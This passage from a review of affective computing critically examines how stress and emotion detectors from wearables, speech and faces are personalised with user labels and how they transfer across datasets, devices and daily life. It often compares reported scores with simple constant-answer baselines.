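The shortage of labels is clear in *Inferring Mood-While-Eating with Smartphone Sensing and Community-Based Model Personalization* (Bangamuarachchi, Chamantha and colleagues, 2023), which used phone data to infer whether students felt positive, neutral or negative while eating. In Mexico, 84 students gave 1,843 reports over about a month, an average of 22 each, and 9.8% of the reports were negative. Of the 61 students whose data the researchers could model, only 25 had reported all three moods, and only four had at least eight negative reports. Six students had at least six negative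 reports, which was enough for a model of their own, and those models averaged 73.5% accuracy.

For everyone else, the researchers built a "community" of similar students. They averaged each student's phone features into one list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. They trained on the students whose similarity to the target user exceeded a cutoff, plus 70% of the target user's own reports, and tested on the other 30%. They repeated the analysis on 24,000 mealtime reports from a study in eight countries. The table gives accuracy for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

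| Training data | Mexico | Eight countries |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 24.1% | 82.4% |
| Other people and 70% of the user's reports | 54.6% | 83.7% |
| Similar people and 70% of the user's reports | 63.8% | 88.3% |
| None: always answer "positive" | about 52% | about 83% |

The user's own reports raised accuracy in Mexico by 30 points, but only to slightly above what always answering "positive" would achieve. The further gain from choosing similar people is probably overstated, because the researchers tried many cutoffs for each student and kept the most accurate. The average student also had only about seven reports in each test set, so a single report moved that student's score by about 14 points.

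They also reported AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of a class above a random example from outside it. The models in the first two rows of the table hardly distinguished the moods, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. Bangamuarachchi and colleagues blame the rarity of negative reports, but AUROC doesn't depend on how common a class is. The community models also need 70% of a user's reports, so they don't work for someone who has just installed the app.

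### Resetting the cutoff

The simplest way to use labels is to adjust the cutoff for detecting stress. Suppose a shared model gives each window a stress score, and among the training people calm windows average 0.3 and stressed ones 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the cutoff is set at 0.5. If a new user's scores are all 0.2 higher, half of their calm windows trigger an alert. Moving the cutoff to 0.7 fixes this. If the user labels two calm and two stressed windows, the midpoint between the two averages is typically off by only 0.05. The labels have to include both states, and moving the cutoff can't help someone like Ben, whose scores fall under stress.

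Montoya-Peña, Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards lightweight stress monitoring on biometric data for IoMT environments*, combined a new cutoff with additional training. They used 44,207 samples of heart and breathing features from WESAD's chest belt, one per heartbeat, each summarising a moving window of 50 beats. They trained the model on 14 people, then adapted it to the fifteenth with that person's first 500 stressed and first 500 non-stressed samples.

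Their best model was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The shared model had 100 trees. The second stage added 20 trees fitted to the new person, then set the cutoff that gave that person the highest balanced accuracy. Average balanced accuracy rose from 80.6% to 95.1% with ten features, and was 95.0% with six.

The 1,000 labels cover about a third of a person's recording, and the 500 stressed ones cover roughly half of the stress test. But consecutive samples share 49 of their 50 beats, so each class contains only about ten non-overlapping windows. A user could supply the same information by marking the start and end of one stressful episode and one calm period, each lasting about six minutes. The labels therefore take much less effort to provide than their number suggests, but they also contain much less varied information. The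 model then has to recognise stress in the rest of the same speech-and-arithmetic test, minutes later.

The reported scores combine the effects of the new cutoff and the 20 trees. Before adaptation, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation across people of 25 points on stressed samples and 21 points on non-stressed samples. Cutoffs that were too high for some people and too low for others would produce such a spread, so resetting them may account for much of the gain. If the search for the best cutoff included any of the samples used for testing, the 95.1% is too high.

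### Fine-tuning

Researchers can also take a network trained on other people and fine-tune it on a new person's labels, usually in smaller steps and for a short time. The number of labels needed depends on how much of the network changes. Retraining the output layer of the earlier 641-parameter network changes 21 parameters. Han and colleagues describe a study of students' wellbeing in which fine-tuning the last layers beat the general model with 10% of a person's data, while fine-tuning every layer needed more than 30% to do so.

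Han and colleagues ran their own tests on five laboratory datasets. They trained on everyone but one person, fine-tuned either the whole network or its last layer on the first 20% to 50% of that person's data in each class, and tested on the rest. They also trained "hybrid" models in a single pass on the other people's data and half of the new person's. The table gives AUROCs for one of their three network designs, with each method at its best setting. The last row comes from a dataset collected in daily life.

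| Dataset and target | No personalisation | Fine-tuning | Hybrid | Group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD, stress | 0.906 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| CASE, arousal | 0.648 | 0.695 | 0.646 | 0.617 |
| K-EmoCon, arousal | 0.487 | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.501 |
| AMIGOS, arousal | 0.490 | 0.546 | 0.518 | 0.521 |
| ASCERTAIN, arousal | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.521 |
| K-EmoPhone, stress | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.525 | 0.530 |

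Across the laboratory data, fine-tuning scored highest in 14 of 27 combinations of dataset, target and network, but its advantage is less certain than that count suggests. Han and colleagues compared four methods with the general model in each combination, 108 comparisons in all, and found four improvements at a significance level of 0.1, when chance alone would produce about five. Their test treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different people, which makes real gains harder to detect. But they also chose each method's best setting by its test score, which favours the personalised models because they had more settings to choose from.

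More data from each person didn't reliably help either. K-EmoPhone has an average of 557 labels per person, but fine-tuning on it didn't improve the results. If Han and colleagues counted one-minute windows, with 15 minutes of data for each self-report, those labels come from only about 37 answers per person.

### Training a model to adapt quickly

Ordinary pretraining optimises weights to work well on average, but these may be a poor starting point for fine-tuning. Meta-learning trains the weights to be a good starting point. *EvoFA* (2024), a method for recognising emotion from EEG with little calibration data, describes two main families of meta-learning. One learns a measure of similarity. A prototypical network, for example, averages the features of a few labelled windows of each class and gives a new window the class with the nearest average. This would work for both Anna and Ben, because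 the averages would come from each person's own windows.

The other family learns starting weights that a few steps of fine-tuning can adapt. Its best-known algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which treats each training person as a task:

1. Start with shared weights θ, and split each training person's labelled data into two parts, A and B.
2. For each person i, take a trial step of fine-tuning on part A: θ_i = θ − α · ∇L_i,A(θ).
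3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ_i on part B.
4. Change the shared weights so that these losses fall: θ ← θ − β · ∇_θ Σ_i L_i,B(θ_i).
5. Repeat with other people. For a new user, carry out only step 2, on their few labels.

The gradient in step 4 passes back through step 2, so the shared weights improve according to how well they work after adaptation.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Let its output be a · b · x, where x is +1 for high gamma power and −1 for low. For simplicity, suppose the right output is always x for Anna and always −x for Ben. Each person's loss is then ½(ab − t)², with t = 1 for Anna and t = −1 for Ben. Ordinary training on both minimises the average loss at ab = 0, so a = 0, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 0 are equally good solutions. At the first, both gradients are zero, so no label from either person moves the weights. From the second, one step with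 α = 0.25 changes b to 0.5t and leaves a at 2, so the output becomes x for Anna and −x for Ben. Step 4 of MAML would favour the second starting point because its loss after adaptation is zero.

Real labels are noisier than this, and MAML can only prepare a model for the kinds of difference found among the training people, and WESAD has just 14 of them. There is little evidence on emotion. Han and colleagues point to promising results but didn't test meta-learning themselves. The clearest support comes from outside emotion recognition. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) describes a meta-learned model of muscle signals that adapted to new people better on average than every baseline, including conventional pretraining, with little data and very few passes through it.

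### Enrolling a speaker

Some speech models use a person's labels without retraining. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's 2024 system takes a small set of labelled recordings, which the speaker supplies once at enrolment, and compresses them into a list of numbers that adjusts the emotion recogniser. A 2023 system by Tran and colleagues also learns a list of numbers for each speaker. It then finds other speakers with similar lists and uses them to correct how often it predicts each emotion, which addresses label shift.

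Facial expressions may suit this kind of calibration best, because a person can often supply a labelled example by making the expression on request. In Eleftheriadis and colleagues' experiment, 50 labelled video frames from a new person gave nearly all the benefit of calibration. But a model can learn from a posed smile only what that person's smile looks like, not how often they smile when they are unhappy.

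### Training on one person alone

A model trained only on its user needs the most labels, and few studies collect enough. It also has no examples of states that the user hasn't yet reported. Its scores can look excellent when the test data come from the same session as the training data, as with the 95% that Li and Washington reported on WESAD. According to Han and colleagues' summary, Tervonen and colleagues found that personal stress models beat the general one on WESAD, where the test data were 20% of the same session. When they held out a whole day at a time from their own recordings, the personal models were no better.

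### Gains for the same number of labels

Most of these studies cannot be compared directly because their data and scoring differ, but *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization* evaluates several methods in one LOSO test on WESAD's wristband data. Its own method needs no labels from the user. For each window, it finds the 16 most similar windows in the user's recording and uses them to adjust the network's features. The table compares this method with fine-tuning the same basic network.

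| Data from the new person | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | People whose accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond rescaling | 84.0% | 77.1% | n/a |
| Unlabelled recording | 87.9% | 81.8% | 71% |
| About 8 labelled windows | 88.1% | 84.9% | 71% |
| About 40 labelled windows | 96.2% | 95.1% | 97% |

Eight labels gave about the same accuracy as none, provided that the method used the unlabelled recording well. When the method could search only the user's earlier windows and other people's recordings, it still reached 87.3% accuracy. With other people's recordings alone, accuracy fell to 78.9%, below that of the general model.

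The jump at 40 labels is probably overstated because the windows overlap. Each lasts 60 seconds, and they start three seconds apart. If the 40 labelled windows were a random sample of a person's 736 or so, nearly nine in ten of the remaining windows would overlap at least one of them. With eight labelled windows, about a third would.

Montoya-Peña and colleagues gave several classifiers the same 1,000 labels and ten features. Before adaptation, the four best general models scored 80% to 81%. Afterwards, XGBoost reached 95.1%, logistic regression 90.9%, and two other tree-based models about 89%. The way a model uses its labels can therefore change its score by about six points, even when the number of labels is fixed.

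### When the person changes after calibration

Calibration fits a model to a person at one time, but that person may later get fitter, start a medication or change jobs. Suppose a user's heart rate is 75 beats a minute at rest and 95 under stress, and calibration sets the cutoff at 85. If training lowers both rates by 12, stress now produces a rate of 83, so the detector misses it and the user sees only that the alerts have stopped. If a hot summer instead raises both rates by 12, the resting rate becomes 87 and the detector reports stress even when the user is calm.

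WESAD has only one session per person, so it can't be used to measure how quickly a calibration becomes outdated. Montoya-Peña and colleagues leave daily shifts in a person's baseline to future work. In the muscle-signal study, sessions from the same person differed less than sessions from different people, so an old calibration may still be better than none.

A watch can follow a changing baseline without labels by updating its average every day. If each day counts for 5% of the new average, the average absorbs about 79% of a lasting change within 30 days. This corrects the detector for a user who has become fitter. But if a user's heart rate has risen through a month of constant stress, the watch gradually comes to treat the stress as normal. The detector can't distinguish these two cases from the recordings alone, but it can with a few answers from the user.

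The user's answers can also show when a calibration is out of date. Suppose a detector was right 80% of the time and then agrees with only 10 of the user's next 20 answers. If it were still 80% accurate, it would agree with 10 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. The system can then collect new labels and give old ones less weight.

iSelf (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2015) was an early system that kept updating itself in this way. It inferred six emotions from phone use, starting with a public model trained on a few labelled samples from ten people. When a prediction was uncertain, it asked the user for a label, and it also collected emotions that the user entered in other apps. It sent each corrected label to a server, which retrained the models and returned them to the phone, for example overnight. Once a user had supplied enough labels, it trained a personal model as well. Accuracy was about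 75% over 30 days and more than 3,600 samples, though all of them came from ten participants.

Prompting the user for a label only when the model is uncertain reduces the number of labels needed, but after a change in the data the model may be confidently wrong. Those errors would not trigger prompts, so some prompts still need to be sent at random.

The labels also need to cover the situations in which the user will rely on the model. Bangamuarachchi and colleagues trained a general mood model on 280,000 reports from the eight countries. With no mealtime reports in its training data, the model was 53.3% accurate overall and 45.6% accurate during meals. As they added up to 15,000 mealtime reports, accuracy during meals rose to 47.8%, but overall accuracy fell to about 50%. If a user answers prompts only at lunch, adapting the model to those labels may therefore make it more accurate at lunch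 but less accurate at other times.

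## Results on new datasets and devices

When a model is applied to a new dataset, the people, sensors, tasks and source of the labels usually change together. A drop in accuracy can come from any of these changes, and few studies vary one while keeping the others constant.

The FEEL benchmark of 2026 is the widest comparison for wearable signals. Singh and colleagues converted 19 public datasets of EDA and PPG recordings to one format, labelled every segment as high or low in arousal and as positive or negative in valence, and then trained and tested 16 models on each dataset.

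### Sixteen models on 19 datasets

The 16 models were two classical classifiers (a random forest and linear discriminant analysis), four neural networks that read hand-made features such as heart rate, three networks that read the raw signal, and seven versions of CLSP, which matches signals with written descriptions of emotion. Singh and colleagues tested the first nine with LOSO and one version of CLSP without further training. They fine-tuned the other six versions on half of a dataset's participants, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The scores of the fine-tuned models therefore apply to new people in a study the models have already learned from, where everyone wore the same device and did the same tasks.

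Two targets (arousal and valence) and three sets of signals (EDA, PPG or both) gave six comparisons per dataset, 114 in total. A version of CLSP performed best in 71 of them. Singh and colleagues count 107 wins for models that use hand-made features, which appears to be the 71 CLSP wins plus 36 for simple models. Networks that read the raw signal won only three.

The results may understate how well the raw-signal networks can perform, because these networks received only 60 samples at a time. The Empatica E4 wristband, which 14 of the datasets used, takes 64 PPG samples a second. Unless the researchers resampled the signal, each 60-sample window lasted less than a second and held about one heartbeat.

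The winning F1 scores averaged about 0.66 and ranged from 0.30 to 0.99. Each is the highest of 16 scores on the test data, so someone who had to choose a model in advance would usually do worse. CLSP had seven of the 16 entries, which gave it more chances to come first than the random forest, which had one.

### Scores that a constant answer would match

On three datasets, the best of the 16 models that Singh and colleagues tested on EDA did no better at identifying negative segments than a program that always answers "negative". That program's F1 score for the negative class is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of segments that are negative, calculated here from the class counts they list. In MOCAS, a dataset of people monitoring security cameras, 82% of segments are negative, so the program scores 0.90, while the best model scored 0.89. In Exercise, a dataset of stress tests and cycling,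 the program scores 0.76 and the best model scored 0.75. In EMOGNITION, a film-clip dataset where only 36% of segments are negative, both score 0.53.

In 11 of the 19 datasets, the best model for predicting valence from EDA scores within 0.03 of a model that always gives the same answer. This assumes that the published F1 is for the negative class, which is likely because the scores match so closely across datasets with very different class shares. If so, many of the best models had learned little more than to give the same answer every time. Scoring well this way is harder on the four-class test, which combines arousal and valence. The best F1 score on MOCAS fell to 0.41 in that test.

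Some models did far better than always giving the same answer. On WESAD, a small neural network using both signals scored 0.98 for valence, compared with 0.67 for always answering "negative". But to fit WESAD into the common format, Singh and colleagues labelled magazine reading and the stress test as negative, and funny clips and meditation as positive. The network has probably learned to recognise the four tasks, since reading a magazine feels little like taking the stress test.

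Other conversions to valence labels are stranger. In the aerobic sessions of the Exercise dataset, pedalling at up to 85 turns a minute counts as positive and anything faster as negative. In ScientISST MOVE, a dataset of everyday movements, greeting someone is positive, while running and lifting a chair are negative. A model that transfers valence between these datasets and a film-clip study has to treat differences in physical effort as if they were differences in how much someone enjoyed a film.

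### Transfer between settings, devices and labels

Singh and colleagues next grouped the datasets by setting, by device and by source of labels, then trained on one group and tested on another. They used nine of the models, including the six fine-tuned versions of CLSP. The table gives the best valence score across all models and signals for each pair of groups. "Semi-realistic" covers a simulated job interview, everyday movements, and the Exercise dataset. The last column gives the F1 score for always answering "negative", calculated from the class counts with all segments pooled.

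| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | Laboratory | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Semi-realistic | Laboratory | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Daily life | Semi-realistic | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Laboratory | Semi-realistic | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Semi-realistic | Daily life | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Laboratory | Daily life | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Empatica E4 | Laboratory devices | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Custom wristband | Laboratory devices | 0.64 | 0.64 |
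| Laboratory devices | Empatica E4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Custom wristband | Empatica E4 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Empatica E4 | Custom wristband | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Laboratory devices | Custom wristband | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Expert labels | Stimulus labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Self-reports | Stimulus labels | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Expert labels | Self-reports | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stimulus labels | Self-reports | 0.59 | 0.76 |
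| Self-reports | Expert labels | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Stimulus labels | Expert labels | 0.87 | 0.85 |

In 11 of the 18 rows, the best model is within 0.04 of the constant answer. It is clearly above the constant answer in only two rows, both of which involve data from daily life.

Models trained on daily-life data scored up to 0.79 for valence and 0.72 for arousal on laboratory data, but at most 0.42 and 0.49 on daily-life datasets held out of training. Singh and colleagues attribute the low held-out scores to how much real-world data vary. They tried nine models on the laboratory data but only two, a random forest and a small neural network, on the held-out datasets, so the laboratory scores are the best of a larger set.

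Differences in class balance may explain much of the rest. Dapper, one of the four daily-life datasets, supplies 70% of the group's segments, and about 90% of Dapper's segments are negative. A model trained on the whole group therefore learns that most segments are negative, which suits the semi-realistic and laboratory data reasonably well. When Dapper is held out for testing, only 25% of the training segments are negative, compared with about 90% of the test segments. This label shift could produce a low score even if the body signals meant the same thing in every dataset.

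The device groups don't isolate the effect of hardware. The "custom wristband" group consists of Dapper alone, so moving to it changes the device, the setting and the mix of emotions at once. The expert-labelled group is also a single dataset, ForDigitStress, which used its own set of sensors to record 38 people in a simulated job interview. Singh and colleagues conclude that expert labels transfer well, with scores of up to 0.76 on self-reported data. But 74% of the expert-labelled segments are negative, so a model trained on them would tend to predict "negative", and always predicting "negative" also scores 0.76 on the self-reported data.

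Models trained on stimulus labels and tested on self-reported data scored at most 0.63 for arousal and 0.59 for valence. Singh and colleagues suggest that task-based labels miss how individuals feel. Class balance could also explain the result, since the negative share was 48% in the stimulus-labelled group and 61% in the self-reported group. The benchmark cannot separate the two explanations.

### Age and gender within the same studies

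Singh and colleagues trained on women and tested on men, and the reverse, using eight datasets. They also split seven datasets into people aged 18 to 25 and people over 25. These gender and age tests come closer to changing only the people, because the training and test data in each test come from the same group of studies.

For arousal, models trained on one gender and tested on the other scored 0.50 to 0.54 with most signals, and up to 0.56. Models trained and tested on the same gender scored 0.51 to 0.56. Gender made little visible difference, but the models hardly worked for either gender. Arousal scores across age groups were similarly low, between 0.43 and 0.56.

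Valence may transfer well between demographic groups, but Singh and colleagues' scores are not evidence for it. Their models scored 0.69 to 0.71 on the other gender and 0.67 to 0.73 on the other age group, but only 0.47 to 0.57 on new people from their own group. They infer that the bodily patterns of valence carry over between groups better than those of arousal. However, always answering "negative" would score about 0.73 on these datasets, and it would be odd for a model trained on women to recognise men's feelings better than one trained on men. The types of model also differed, with random forests or small neural networks doing best in every within-group test and CLSP in most cross-group tests.

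### The same people wearing four devices

A cleaner way to find the effect of a device is to put several on the same person. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this with 35 undergraduates at Northeastern University in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*. Each student wore a Garmin Forerunner 55s watch, a Polar H10 chest strap and an Empatica E4, and was connected to a Biopac MP160, a laboratory recorder. After ten minutes of rest, the students counted backwards in sevens, heard sudden loud noises and held their hands in ice water, with four minutes for each task and rests in between.

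The team compared models trained on the other students' recordings from the same device with models it had built in 2020 from earlier studies. The earlier models were trained on data from chest straps and E4 wristbands, with mental arithmetic as the only stressor. The table gives the median AUROC across students for telling rest from the arithmetic task.

| Device | Signals | Trained on the other students | Trained on earlier studies |
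|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin watch | Heart | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| Polar chest strap | Heart | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Empatica E4 | Heart | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Empatica E4 | Heart and EDA | 0.953 | 0.723 |
| Biopac recorder | Heart | 0.755 | 0.794 |
| Biopac recorder | Heart and EDA | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The heart-based model performed as well on new students and a new watch as it had in its original studies, but the E4's score with EDA fell from 0.953 to 0.723. New hardware can't explain the drop, because the earlier model had learned from E4 recordings. That model worked almost perfectly on EDA from the Biopac but poorly on new EDA from the type of wristband it had learned from.

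Amin and colleagues suspect that the quality of E4 data varies from one study to the next. The spread across students fits this idea. A quarter of them had an AUROC of about 0.40 or lower, which is worse than guessing, while another quarter were above 0.96. The team also rescaled each student's EDA so that the lowest reading became 0 and the highest 1, which could make a few bad readings matter more. If stress raises a student's skin conductance from 1 to 3 microsiemens, but a loose strap pushes the reading to 21 for ten seconds, the real rise takes up only a tenth of the scale.

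With heart signals alone, the Biopac scored lowest of the four devices, although it was the reference instrument. Its heartbeat intervals came from separate software, so the comparison reflects differences in signal processing as well as in the devices.

The choice of stressor mattered more than the choice between the Garmin and the Polar. When Amin and colleagues counted all three tasks as stress, the Garmin's AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.73, even with a model trained on the other students. The earlier model, whose training data included no ice water or loud noises, did about as well, at 0.748. With EDA added, the Biopac still reached 0.984 on all three tasks, but the rest period always came first, so drift during the session may have raised the score.

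### The same device in four studies

*Machine learning-based automatic stress detection* (Calza-Metre and Borzì, 2026) instead uses four datasets recorded with the same device, the E4. One is WESAD. In another, by Campanella and colleagues, 29 people alternated rest with Lego assembly, arithmetic and a presentation of their CV. AffectiveRoad contains recordings of nine drivers in and around Tunis, and VerBio contains recordings of students speaking to real and virtual audiences.

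In LOSO tests within each dataset, convolutional networks trained on the raw signals had F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.96, and classical models with hand-made features did almost as well, at 0.69 to 0.95. Both did worse on datasets they had not been trained on. The networks' F1 fell more, by 21% on average, apparently because they had learned more that was specific to one study. All the datasets were recorded with the same wristband, so the loss must come from differences in the people, tasks, labels or recording conditions.

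The labels alone could account for some of it. Observers in both AffectiveRoad and VerBio rated stress continuously from 0 to 1, but Calza-Metre and Borzì had to turn these ratings into two classes. For the drivers, they counted ratings of 0.75 and above as stress, which divided the data about evenly. For the speakers, they set the cutoff at 0.20, because at 0.5 most speakers would have had almost no stressed windows. A rating of 0.5 therefore counts as calm in a car but stressed in front of an audience, and no device or feature could resolve that inconsistency.

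Transfer learning, in which a model trained on one dataset provides the starting point for training on another, narrowed the gap. This is the dataset-level version of fine-tuning on one user, and it needs data from the new setting. It can therefore help a company only if the company runs a pilot study before launching a product.

Earlier studies had found losses of about the same size. Calza-Metre and Borzì describe a 2023 study by Benchekroun and colleagues in which heart-based classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.81 within one dataset and 0.61 across two datasets. In 2024, Prajod and colleagues found that whether a model transferred depended largely on the type of stressor. Models trained on social stress worked better on other social stress than on mental tasks. In 2025, Ladakis and colleagues converted the features of several open datasets to a common form and pooled them. Accuracy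 exceeded 80% within the pool but was around 70% on participants the model had never seen.

Pooling datasets gives a model more varied training data but does not solve the problem of generalising to new ones. Tests on outside data were rare for a long time. In a 2022 review of 33 studies that used public datasets, Vos and colleagues found that only a minority tested their models on any outside data.

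### Anxiety in three datasets

Anxiety detection adds a difficulty because two studies can use the word "anxiety" for different comparisons. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, recruited 111 students at an institute in Bhopal, India, and analysed data from 102. Sensors recorded the students' ECG and EDA while, in groups of three, they gave a short speech, held a discussion and then had individual interviews. After each activity they answered five questions, and those who scored at least 15 out of 25 were labelled anxious for the whole activity.

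The researchers tried 31 combinations of features with five classifiers and a neural network. When they trained and tested on the speech, the best AUROC was 0.82. But the training and test windows came from the same students, and every window from one student's speech had the same label, so a model could score well by recognising the student. When they trained on one activity and tested on another, the best AUROC for each pair of activities was between 0.57 and 0.65. The students were the same, so the drop reflects the change of activity, the fact that recognising the student no longer helped, or both.

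Sahu and colleagues had expected better results because the signals had similar distributions in all three activities. Similar distributions don't rule out concept shift, though, since a student can have much the same heart rate when anxious in an interview as when at ease in a discussion.

The tests on new people used WESAD and the Anxiety Phase Dataset, in which 95 young adults gave a speech and rated their distress. Models trained on the Indian activities reached best AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.74 on these datasets, depending on the pair of activity and dataset. These are again the best of many attempts on the test data. Averaged over the six pairs, no combination of features detected more than half of the anxious windows. The combination with the highest average AUROC, 0.62, detected 47.7% of them and correctly classified 73.1% of the non-anxious ones.

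When models were trained on the two outside datasets and tested on the Indian students, the best combination identified 59% of anxious windows and 55% of non-anxious windows. These averages appear to cover only two of the six pairs, because Sahu and colleagues left out results in which a model recognised fewer than half of the non-anxious windows.

Transfer between the two speech datasets, India and the Anxiety Phase Dataset, had best AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, no better than transfer between different activities. The best results came from testing on WESAD, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the activity. In WESAD, the model has to separate a stress test from quiet reading in the same person. In the other two datasets, it has to separate people who felt anxious while giving a speech from people who didn't, which is harder because speaking raises nearly everyone's heart rate.

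EDA features differed most between the datasets. Sahu and colleagues measured EDA on the fingers, while WESAD's belt measured it on the trunk. With EDA features alone, the best model trained on the Indian speeches labelled every WESAD window as non-anxious. This fits the E4 result from Boston, in which heart signals also transferred better than EDA. EDA can separate rest from stress almost perfectly within one study, but its level depends on where the electrodes are placed and how well they touch the skin.

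### Speech and faces

Speech models have far more recordings to learn from, but their databases differ even more, in language, recording quality and whether the speakers are actors. In 2010, Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues ran about 1,800 evaluations on six databases of emotional speech for *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*. Models did much worse on a database they had not trained on than within their own, and results varied widely between pairs of training and test databases.

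Large pretrained models have changed which features transfer best. *SER Evals* (Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem, 2024) tested such models on emotional speech in several languages, both within and across datasets. Whisper, a speech transcription model, transferred between languages better than models pretrained only on unlabelled speech. The team also corrected the predictions for differences in how common each emotion was, which the wearable comparisons above did not do. They still found that models need to generalise better.

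Speech models for mental health show the same weakness. Sahu and colleagues cite work by Pillai and colleagues in which models trained on a single dataset to detect suicidal thoughts from speech performed poorly on other datasets.

For faces, much of the published progress was hard to interpret because each group chose its own training dataset and feature-extraction network. In *Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen, Pu and colleagues (2021) showed that these choices affect the results, and re-ran leading adaptation methods using the same choices for every method. They argue that features of small regions, such as the corners of the mouth, transfer better than features of the whole face. Studio photos and photos gathered from the web differ in lighting, pose and background, which affect the whole image more than the shape of a mouth.

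Most face datasets also take their labels from people who judged the pictures. When a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another, its score therefore depends on whether the two sets of judges would give the same face the same label, such as angry.

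## Results in daily life and across countries

Laboratory researchers choose when stress begins and record people who are mostly sitting still, whereas researchers studying daily life have to wait for stress to occur and then ask about it. *Large-scale wearable data reveal digital phenotypes for daily-life stress detection* (Smets, Rios Velazquez and colleagues, 2018) reports a daily-life study of 1,002 office workers at 11 companies in technology, banking and the public sector. From a Thursday morning to the following Monday evening, each person wore a chest patch that recorded heart activity and a wristband that recorded skin conductance and temperature. Twelve times a day, a phone app asked them to rate their highest stress in the past hour on a five-point scale.

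The average participant answered 25 of about 60 prompts. Half of the answers were "not at all" stressed and only 0.3% were "extremely", so Smets and colleagues merged the top three levels, which made up 14% of the answers. In a leave-one-subject-out test on the 568 people with complete data, a random forest distinguished no, light and high stress with an average F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.36 for always answering "no stress". They conclude that this generalised model is not accurate enough for practical use.

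The signals changed only slightly with stress. Heart rate averaged 72.1 beats a minute during periods without stress and 74.6 during high stress. One person's resting rate typically varies by about 3 beats from day to day, so a difference of 2.5 beats is weak evidence of stress in any single hour.

### Small and large physiological range

Smets and colleagues also compared the 103 people on whom the classifier scored above 0.66 with the 216 on whom it scored below 0.33. The first group showed a larger difference between calm and highly stressed periods in 15 of the 18 signal features. The second group slept worse and had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. Smets and colleagues infer that people in poorer health have a blunted bodily response to stress, and recommend separate models for people with small and large physiological ranges.

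Much of the difference in scores could simply reflect how often each group reported stress. The best-classified group reported no stress in 86% of answers and the worst-classified group in 26%. The published baseline suggests that the F1 score weights each class by how common it is. If so, a model that always predicted "no stress" would score about 0.80 for the first group and 0.11 for the second. Smets and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance could explain the gap.

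The larger range of the best-classified group is also based on little data. High stress made up 2% of roughly 31 answers per person, or less than one answer each. Differences based on so few hours are noisy, which can make a range look large. Healthier people may well react more strongly, but these data can't separate that from the effect of their reporting less stress.

### Movement, rare stress and late labels

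Movement can look like stress, so Smets and colleagues discarded periods of high activity. Their F1 score therefore applies only to times when the wearer was fairly still. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (2023), Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues had students wear the Empatica E4. They could detect only 27% of the intervals between heartbeats, so they abandoned heart rate variability.

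Movement adds to the false alerts that are already a problem when stress is rare. In the earlier example of a user who is stressed 5% of the time, 30% of the detector's alerts were correct. Suppose the user is moving in a fifth of the calm windows, and the detector wrongly flags half of those. The false alarm rate rises from 10% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and only 19% of alerts are correct.

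Labels are given after the event and cover too much time. In the office study, the software applied each answer to the whole preceding hour. If a ten-minute argument was the only stress in that hour, the other 50 minutes were also labelled as stressed, so a perfect detector that flagged only the argument would be scored as finding only a sixth of the stressed minutes.

Many labels and sensor readings are missing from data collected in daily life. In the Dutch smartwatch study by Siepe and colleagues, the typical student was missing a third of the stress reports and 42% of the watch's stress readings. The watch gives no stress score during physical activity, so some of these gaps are not random.

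### An exam week and an ordinary week

Tutunji and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the type of week, exam or ordinary, as the label. In their study, 83 first-year medical and biomedical students in the Netherlands wore the wristband during a week that ended in important exams and during an ordinary week, and answered six surveys a day. A random forest then predicted which week each survey came from, using the student's mood ratings, ten minutes of signals recorded just before the survey, or both. The table gives the share of surveys it assigned to the wrong week.

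| Input | Trained on the student's own data | Trained on the other students |
|---|---|---|
| Mood ratings | 33.5% | 45.9% |
| Body signals | 36.1% | 48.4% |
| Both | 29.9% | 42.4% |

Models trained on a student's own data clearly did better than group models. With body signals alone, the group model was no better than chance.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, students had lower bodily arousal in the exam week, with fewer skin conductance responses and a lower maximum heart rate. A detector trained on a laboratory stress test would therefore tend to rate that week as calmer. Pleasant excitement also raises arousal, and students felt less positive that week, but the drop in positive mood accounted for only about 7% of the fall in the size of skin conductance responses.

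The advantage of personal data is probably overstated. The researchers tested each personal model on one survey at a time and trained it on all the others, including those from a few hours earlier and later. As in the EEG experiments that showed each class in one long block, the model could use anything that differed between the weeks to tell them apart, even a change in skin temperature caused by warmer weather. Each student had only one exam week, so the study can't show whether a personal model would recognise a later one.

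The label is also a rough measure of how students felt at a given moment. When the researchers split each student's stress ratings into high and low at the median, 45% of surveys did not match the type of week they came from.

### Watch scores and wearers' answers

Siepe and colleagues compared Garmin's commercial smartwatch stress score with the stress reported by 730 of their Garmin wearers. When a student's reported stress rose by one point on a scale of 1 to 7, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points on a scale of 0 to 100. A rise of one standard deviation in reported stress went with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the score.

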